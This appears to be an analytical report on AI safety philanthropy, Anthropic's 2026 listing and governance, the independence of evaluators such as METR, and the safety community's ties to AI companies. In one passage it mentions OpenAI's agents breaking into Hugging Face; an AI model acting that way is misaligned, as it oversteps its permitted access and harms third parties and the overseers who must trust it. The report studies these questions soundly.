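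The founders have verifiably given away only a small part of what they pledged. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donor gives up ownership immediately and later recommends where the money should go. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price, or roughly 2 percent of what he has pledged. He still votes them under proxy agreements.

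The founders would also lose little control by keeping their pledges. The founders' special share carries a majority of the ordinary votes, and each founder could give away 98 percent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing and still keep a say over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, separately appoints a majority of the board.

A revocable pledge gives the donor more influence over charities than a completed gift does. A nonprofit that hopes for a founder's money in 2030 has reason to stay on good terms with that founder until then. If the founders had put the shares into an independent foundation, its grantees would have much less reason to care what the founders thought of them.

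Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with stock of its own, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the match for early hires was three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million worth of shares sent $4 million to charity. The company says that roughly half its staff use the match. Existing shareholders in effect pay for it. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found a non-cash charity expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. Completed gifts are final, but many of the 5,300 staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of this money is still to come.

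The last channel is the company's own Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the new fund will hold 5 percent of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent the company's value rises above a set baseline. The first 5 percent is 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would be worth about 2.1 times as much (1.5 × 7/5).

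Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company and not a charity. It chose this form so it could switch between different kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations but otherwise decides what they pay for. The extra 2 percent is at the board's discretion. Stockholders' approval would therefore require Anthropic to set the shares aside but would not give any outside group a claim on them.

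The fund will probably also do the least of any channel for outside AI safety work. Anthropic said it keeps its safety research inside the company because the research also has commercial value. The company's main example of what the fund might do was to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

Nobody knows how much of this money AI safety will get. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety and global health. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writings influence many of these donors, hopes the money will fight extreme poverty. At least one founder plans to give to a government savings programme for American children. Even 1 percent of the founders' pledges would give AI safety $1.1 billion, slightly more than the field's largest grantmaker expects to spend on it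 in 2026.

### Coefficient Giving and the money it expects

That grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated table on the EA Forum, lists 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth $400 million in total, and reports that it plans to give $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 total is more than 200 times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2014. Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, gave $60 million in 2025 and expects to give $350 million in 2026.

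Coefficient Giving depends less on one couple than it once did. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all causes, more than doubled the amount that came from donors other than Good Ventures, and changed its name to reflect its growing number of funders, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Very little of that money can have come from selling Anthropic shares, which began trading only in November 2026.

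But the prospect of AI money already affects what Coefficient Giving spends. On 30 November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced an increase that brings its commitments to the charities GiveWell recommends to $4.5 billion over three years. It made the increase partly because it expects philanthropic funding from Good Ventures and others to grow a lot. This money is for global health, much of it for malaria. Coefficient Giving may well budget for AI safety on the same expectations, and it would have to cut back if they proved wrong.

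In September its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed. Stan (2026) concluded from this, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations (roughly, a financial contract whose value follows the price of something else). If the companies' shares fall, the budgets of the people who check on them will fall too.

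Her example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate.

Redwood was investigating OpenAI, while the couple behind its main funder had been early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. If that connection had any effect, it would have tempted Redwood to be too harsh on OpenAI, not too lenient. The couple had moved their shares by then, so they no longer stood to profit personally, though the nonprofit that now holds the shares does. The connection is a good reason to read Redwood's findings carefully, but it isn't evidence that Redwood distorted them.

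Stan's argument also holds even if no one at an evaluator owns shares. Someone who cares about AI safety, holds no stock and takes no money from any company may still expect Anthropic's employees to fund the causes she cares about. She then has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to do well. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are based on what a person owns, so they would not cover this.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. From October 2026, its standard practice is to pass on any shares it receives this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, so by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving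 commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

This is a sacrifice, because a funder that spends $1 billion a year on AI safety could easily have used the proceeds. But the policy covers only the equity that Coefficient Giving receives for its own funding, which is a small part of the problem. It leaves out the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025 and the gifts that Coefficient Giving may receive from newly rich employees of AI companies.

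The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company, a stake that Olson put at about $130 billion in October. The foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and expects to make $250 million worth in 2026. A group that took one of these grants and then assessed OpenAI would have an obvious conflict of interest.

### Who pays METR

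METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses whether their developers risk losing control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Because governments and journalists cite its measurements, the reliability of much public knowledge about these companies depends on METR's independence.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Since then it has received money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, among many others, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. This is a much broader base than the AI safety field used to have. In 2013, three people gave MIRI more than half of its money. Pew and Packard also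 have no particular stake in whether MIRI's ideas were right.

The companies do give METR free use of their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR would have to raise more money if the companies withdrew this free use.

According to its *Why donate?*, METR also refuses any donation made by or at the direction of an employee of a frontier AI company. Its earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She admitted in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

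The new rule costs METR a lot of potential funding, which it would not have given up if it mainly wanted to grow. Barnes had also written that fundraising limited how many researchers METR could hire, since AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. Thousands of AI employees, many of them sympathetic to METR's work, are now rich, and METR is turning down their donations just as they have more to give.

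The rule leaves some gaps. Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's funders, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. Other donors work at Jane Street, which bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. None of these people works for an AI company, so the rule does not apply to them, although several stand to gain far more from Anthropic's success than an ordinary engineer there does. Money from AI employees could perhaps also reach METR through a pooled fund, such as Longview's, because the fund's managers choose the grantees rather than the donors.

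So the companies don't pay METR, but it depends partly on money from their early shareholders. It's hard to tell from a list of donors how much this matters. Tallinn, for example, says he wants a halt to the training of new models, so an evaluator trying to please him would be unlikely to go easy on Anthropic. How METR acted when it had something awkward to report is more useful evidence.

Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its *Support us* page describes these as part of a diversified portfolio and promises to disclose any research sponsorship from industry. A sensible argument for the investments is that if AI advances quickly, Epoch will have more to study, and the shares it holds will have grown to pay for the work. But they also mean that Epoch gains financially if AI companies prosper. METR's approach is cleaner, though Epoch's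 openness at least lets readers take that interest into account.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, two weeks before the company listed. For one, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and METR took no payment.

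METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

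METR's other document reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on AI doing AI research. In the public report, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

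Anthropic's August statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave the public a more reassuring impression than the company's own numbers supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

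METR's estimate of 1.9, published just before the largest share sale in history, is weaker evidence of its independence than it looks, because the estimate may not have embarrassed Anthropic. Investors about to buy shares may have been delighted to hear from a respected outsider that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. METR's donors, who tend to worry that AI is moving too quickly, would not have been surprised either. Pressure from both groups would push the estimate up. It is to METR's credit that it also published results that made the number look less secure, including a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis and an estimate of only 1.4 when it counted models from all developers.

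The criticism of the risk report is better evidence of the evaluator's independence. Investors and donors gain little from learning that a company chose a reassuring phrase, and Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed the criticism. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's goodwill could have ignored the difference between 1.97 and 2, and nobody outside would have known.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the private report and the data. But it had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it used this right on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for people who want to avoid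 a race, and METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had happened and how much they mattered. Still, readers cannot check METR's estimate against most of the evidence behind it. They have to trust METR, which is why it matters so much who pays METR.

The redactions probably limit METR's independence more than its donors' shares do. A fall in Anthropic's share price might reduce METR's income in a few years, through a long chain of other people's decisions, but Anthropic can refuse METR access next month, which would leave METR with nothing to assess.

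### What sponsorship does to drug studies

The best measurements of how a funder's interests affect research come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies did.

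This is a moderate effect, and most sponsored studies are presumably honest. It is more worrying that the usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. A reader could find nothing wrong with a sponsored trial's methods and still have reason to expect its result to be too favorable. Similarly, METR's careful methods are not enough to show that money has not influenced its work.

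The ratios themselves do not apply to AI evaluators, though. A drug company pays for the trial directly and often chooses the dose and the comparison treatment. Anthropic pays METR nothing, and most of METR's funders have no known shares in Anthropic. A drug company also wants a particular result, whereas some of METR's supporters would most like Anthropic to do well and others would most like it to stop. If METR has a bias, it could run in either direction, and it might well be towards alarm.

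No one could measure such a bias yet. The Cochrane reviewers had thousands of studies to compare, many on similar questions, but only a handful of outside groups have ever assessed an AI company from the inside. No group without links to the AI safety community has repeated METR's work at Anthropic with the same access.

The comparison is strongest on data. A drug company that owns a trial's results can decide which of them other people see, and Anthropic had much the same power over METR's evidence without paying for the study.

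## Whether the companies and the safety community still act as one

Critics sometimes dismiss a company's alignment research as the AI safety community's own work done inside a company. Founding ties alone can't show that this is true today, because people who start something together often part ways. For the claim to hold, the companies and the community must also still share members, someone in the community must still be able to decide what a company does, and both must still want much the same things.

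Anthropic is the best test of whether the companies and the safety community still act as one, because its founders and first investors had the closest ties to the community. If Anthropic and the community don't act as one, DeepMind and OpenAI probably don't act as one with it either. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and the OpenAI directors closest to the community left the board after dismissing Altman in 2023.

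### How the community spreads its views

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. By their account, it formed when overlapping circles merged: effective altruists, people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad), and longtermists, who think the far future should count heavily in moral decisions.

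Ahmed and her colleagues looked at the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. Navaie, who describes the study as an ethnography, reports that they found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. All of these activities can pass on opinions along with information. A career adviser has a view about which jobs do the most good, and a prize competition pays newcomers to work on questions that members of the community chose.

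The paper by Ahmed and colleagues opens with an invented computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that one community has shaped most of the big decisions in her life and is starting to shape how companies and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues consider this close to a real career path. Most of MIRI's 2013 donors had come to the subject in a similar way, through Yudkowsky's blog posts.

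If many employees have followed this path, you can't tell much about where a company's staff get their ideas from who employs them. But the study can't show how many have, because Ahmed and her colleagues looked at the community's own forums and competitions, where most people are members. An engineer who left Google for Anthropic for better pay would not turn up there. They also chose not to examine other groups concerned with AI closely, so it's hard to tell whether AI safety is more closed than other specialities, most of which have their own jargon and judge people by reputation.

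In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, a grantmaking body attached to FTX, funded many of the safety community's organisations and media projects. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that its members, now spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, will keep contributing to the global debate about AI. That is a fairly modest claim, because people can contribute to a debate for years without getting a company to do anything.

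Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes the separation to safety researchers' choice to build their own intellectual world outside the universities. This freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths, such as independent reviewers. Navaie proposes relying less on reputation and more on published evidence and disclosed adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge the community's claims. This would be an improvement, but only if some outsiders took the trouble to do so.

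### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured a different boundary, between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Fewer than one paper in ten was mixed. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

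They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but is included in both fields' figures. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between the fields.

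These percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors had written on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned each to a side. Leaving them out would make the separation look sharper than it is.

Most of the concentration that Roytburg and Miller found in the co-author links between AI safety and AI ethics comes from a few people writing a great many papers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that only a few people hold the fields together. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains. Their result on distance is clearer, since only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and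 one ethics author connect within five steps, against 21.5 percent under random labels.

These findings don't distinguish companies from the safety community, because Roytburg and Miller did not sort authors by employer. Their safety keywords include general terms such as "autonomous systems", so many of the 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety have probably never been involved with LessWrong or effective altruism. They also left out company reports, preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears. Still, their results are good evidence that safety researchers seldom work with the scholars best placed to disagree with them. Agreement among safety researchers, whoever employs them, is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a more mixed field.

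### People who moved between funders and companies

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest case of one person working on both sides. He ran the grantmaker that supplied much of the safety field's money, and he sat on OpenAI's board as part of a grant. Since January 2025 he has worked for Anthropic, where his wife is president. The safety groups whose funding he once decided assess the company. But he has had family ties to Anthropic since it was founded, so his move is weak evidence of what other funders would do.

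Paul Christiano has moved around even more. He worked on alignment at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, went to the US government's AI testing centre, and in 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His appointments by two rival companies and a government probably have more to do with a shortage of experts whom everyone trusts than with any plan by the community to place its people.

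Moskovitz also served as a board observer at Anthropic, according to the New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine quotes. He could attend board meetings and give his views, but he couldn't vote.

These are a few prominent people at Anthropic, which grew from about 40 employees in 2022 to 5,300 in 2026. The 2014 LessWrong census found only 42 respondents who worked in AI. Most of Anthropic's staff must have come from outside the community of that time, though some younger employees may have followed a path like that of Ahmed's student. The company's membership therefore overlaps with the community's among the founders and senior figures, likely among the alignment researchers, and probably only a little in the rest of the company.

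### The trustees who elect most of the board

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 Anthropic gave part of the power to elect directors to people who own no shares in it, by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' interests against the public's when its decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic.

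The Trust's trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By October 2026 the Trust chose four of the board's seven directors.

All five of the first trustees had some link to effective altruism or AI safety:

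- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, had been a managing director of GiveWell before he took over the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment.
- Zach Robinson was interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation and had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.
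- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity whose deworming programme GiveWell had recommended. Hers was the weakest link, since it concerned global health and had nothing to do with AI.

Shah is the only one of them left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others now serving. Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and security. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, whose team helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it quoted Daniela Amodei saying that his experience would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workforces and economies, a different concern from losing control of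 AI.

After reading the filing for the share sale, Mowshowitz judged that the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. None of the four became known for alignment research, and three had distinguished careers outside the safety community. The community has less chance of overseeing Anthropic through the Trust now than it had in 2023, if it ever hoped to do so.

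The trustees' independence from Anthropic is also incomplete. They serve one-year terms and choose new trustees, but Anthropic has said they consult the company when choosing. The fifth seat fell vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had no financial stake while he was a trustee. But even with a ban on owning shares, a trustee who might later want a job at the company has some reason to get on well with its managers.

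### The founders' single share

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights when it went public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) describes five classes of stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote together |
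| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | The seven founders together, as one share | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, as one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so together they can decide almost everything put to stockholders, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Anthropic can't dilute that share by issuing new stock, and it warns investors in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

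Dario Amodei can't use this power alone. The share belongs to a company that all seven founders own, and if most of them can't agree on how to vote, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The power lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. Reuters reported in September that the plan copied a founder-control arrangement at the software company Palantir (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, Business Standard, 2026).

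Once the founders' share has gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the board in any year. Most large American companies now elect all their directors annually, Reuters adds, which makes them answer more quickly to shareholders.

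### Who can overrule whom

The Trust has less power over Anthropic than its majority on the board suggests. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a new model was too dangerous could not order the company to withhold it. They could advise against release, and if the directors ignored them, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected with others who might dismiss the chief executive.

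Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article in German, goes further and says the Trust has the power to stop company decisions. The two accounts are consistent if this power is narrow or works only through the directors. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement.

A vacant seat weakens the Trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), names the directors just before the listing. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that ordinary shareholders filled, and Yasmin Razavi held the one that belonged to investors with preferred stock. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.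 Its fourth seat was empty. If the two sides had disagreed, the vote would have been tied three to three, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

The Trust could have ended this weakness by filling the seat, and Anthropic may have changed the tie-break rule in the charter it adopted for the listing. The Trust's directors also don't have to vote as a group. But Anthropic wrote that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

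Others can overrule the Trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper on the governance of mission-driven companies, according to which a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. Fortune called this power a kill switch. In October, loops found no such provision in the company's charter and assumed it must be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the listing documents that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

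OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, but by threatening to leave they defeated the board's attempt to remove the chief executive. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees a legal say on some matters, which Reuters described as a tie-breaking vote. Anthropic trustees who tried to remove a popular chief executive would face the same pressure from staff, and might also face an employee vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no at Anthropic when money and mission conflict. The Trust can try, but it would need the support of directors and probably a good part of the staff.

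The evidence on control supports a narrow version of the critics' claim. Seven people who came out of the safety community, or worked closely with it, run Anthropic and can keep running it as long as three of them stay. Nobody in the community outside the company can direct them. Moskovitz had a non-voting seat, Tallinn owns less than 2 percent, and most of the trustees now come from outside the community.

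### The donors who broke with Anthropic

Moskovitz had written in several social media posts that Anthropic was advancing too quickly for society to control, and he repeated the criticism on the day its shares began trading. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times. He said AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should "slow down and stop racing". He had earlier helped fund OpenAI, but criticised it and fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business.

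His statement is credible because it went against a company he had helped start, on the day its success was most visible. But he was careful to ask the same of everyone at the frontier, so a person could agree with all of it and still think that Anthropic should keep up with its rivals until they all slow down together.

Tallinn went further in December and called for a halt to training. According to Dina, he told the BBC that no government had yet understood what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. He had already criticised Anthropic over the 2023 pause letter, so the disagreement is more than three years old. He is now mainly asking governments to act, and a law that stopped every company at once would not require Anthropic to give up its lead.

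### Anthropic's reasons for going on

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, even if its competitors did not, whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The commitment had been part of its safety framework, the published policy in which a company names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers.

Anthropic now argues that limits on the pace of AI must cover the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, the company will accept outside evaluators inside its offices without waiting for others, but it thinks the rest of what it calls pacing the frontier will work only if every leading company takes part. The reasoning is presumably that if one careful company stops, its customers and researchers will go to rivals, the rivals will train the next models anyway, and it will have less influence over what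 happens next.

This is a serious argument, and Tallinn used a version of it when he put money into AI companies to displace investors who cared less. But any company in a race can make it at any stage, and Altman gave Musk much the same reason in 2015 for starting OpenAI. A promise to stop even if rivals continue matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that withdraws it because rivals would gain has withdrawn most of what it promised. People who relied on that promise when they joined or praised Anthropic have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

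Anthropic has joined the debate over what shared limits should look like. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a December reply that this measure has stayed useful while benchmarks have become less so, and that laboratories can check it early. But he objected that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that a laboratory could make its score look worse without weakening the model. He worried most that a cap on this measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier.

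He used OpenAI's figures as an example. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with an error of about 0.876 against 0.902, although o3 had much more reinforcement learning and was the stronger reasoner. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A legal cap at that level, the kind of limit Tallinn favoured in 2023, would therefore not have covered most of them.

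Kaplan's objections are technically reasonable, and a bad limit could do harm. They also suit a company that would rather not have this limit, and readers can't yet tell which measure Anthropic would accept instead. His answer would persuade more of Anthropic's critics if it included a proposal that would bind the company at some definite point.

The disputes show that Anthropic does not take instructions from its first funders, but they show much less about whether the two sides hold different beliefs. Anthropic warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Tallinn fears too. Anthropic and Tallinn disagree about whether a careful company should keep developing AI when others won't stop. Their disagreement provides little evidence about whether the danger is real, because both sides learned to fear it in the same circles.

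### One movement, or a movement without its companies

Some critics would find these quarrels rather unimportant. Ahmed's study appeared in a journal issue whose editors, Burrell and Metcalf, argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they describe the ability to shape how people talk about AI as a form of power. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed similarly treats familiar stories about AI, such as a race between nations or a threat to human existence, as political tools that help decide what governments fund. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on her study to argue that the culture of AI safety drives much of today's research and policymaking.

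On this view, Moskovitz and Anthropic belong to the same movement. A minister who listens to both will hear that the main question about AI is whether people can control very powerful machines, and much less about biased systems or lost jobs. The critics have a point here. Tallinn's halt and Kaplan's limits would both focus policy on the dangers of future models, and the separation that Roytburg and Miller measured makes it likely that neither side often hears the ethics researchers' objections.

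The evidence Ahmed and her colleagues published in 2024 supports a claim about shared ideas and how they spread much better than a claim about coordinated action. It also predates the disputes over Anthropic's listing. The small group of industrialists is less united than the phrase suggests. Thiel funded both MIRI and DeepMind, and he now warns audiences about people like Yudkowsky.

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Mowshowitz hold a view closer to the opposite, that the movement's companies have stopped listening to it. The New York Times described leaders of AI safety nonprofits who fear that the stock market's expectations will outweigh safety at companies like Anthropic. Several facts support these views. Anthropic dropped the pause, its directors come mainly from business and government, and the Trust has filled with prominent outsiders. Investors also put more money into Anthropic in a single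 2026 round than the safety community has ever had.

The movement may have had less to lose than its disappointed donors believe. Anthropic's founders wrote in 2021 that they wanted to build more capable AI systems, and they had already done so at OpenAI. The donors invested knowing this. They probably expected the founders' worry about AI to make them stop where the donors would have stopped, but neither side published any such promise at the time. The pause commitments, which came later, were the nearest thing to one.

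Anthropic's decisions since then fit neither view completely. The company held back Claude in 2022 and let METR study its internal data in 2026, which the safety community wanted but no one could have forced it to do. But it gave up its promise to pause, which the community wanted more and which would have cost the company far more to keep.

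## What a company's adoption proves when it shares the field's origins

Anthropic's use of a method from alignment research may be weak evidence that the method's inventors were right, even though the company no longer takes direction from its first funders and makes the decision itself. Its founders believed in alignment research before they started the company, and anyone who knew them in 2021 could have predicted that they would use it.

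### The steps from "companies use it" to "the field is right"

Anyone who cites a company's adoption of a method as support for the field assumes that the company uses the method, that its staff use it because they think it works, and that they would have rejected it if it worked badly. The argument also depends on the success they see being evidence for the field's claims. Preference training can make a chatbot more popular, for example, without showing that the same training would control a machine far more intelligent than its trainers.

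*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981), an essay on how scientists cross-check their results, gives a formula for the reliability of an argument with several steps. If each of m steps has a probability p₀ of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the whole argument holds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. With four steps that are each 90 percent likely to be right, that is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Each added step that might fail lowers the probability further, so an argument with several such steps is less secure than its weakest step.

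There are some of these assumptions that a founding tie doesn't undermine. People who believe in a method are probably more likely to use it in earnest than people who adopted it to please a regulator. But the tie does undermine the assumption that believers would have rejected a bad method.

### The likelihood ratio, with two companies

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the observation looks.

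Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular alignment method does what its inventors say. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a company founded to do alignment work would adopt the method with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so an observer who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should raise that to 51.4 percent after learning of the adoption. Now suppose a company with no ties to the field would adopt the method with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 3, and learning of this adoption instead should raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 75 percent.

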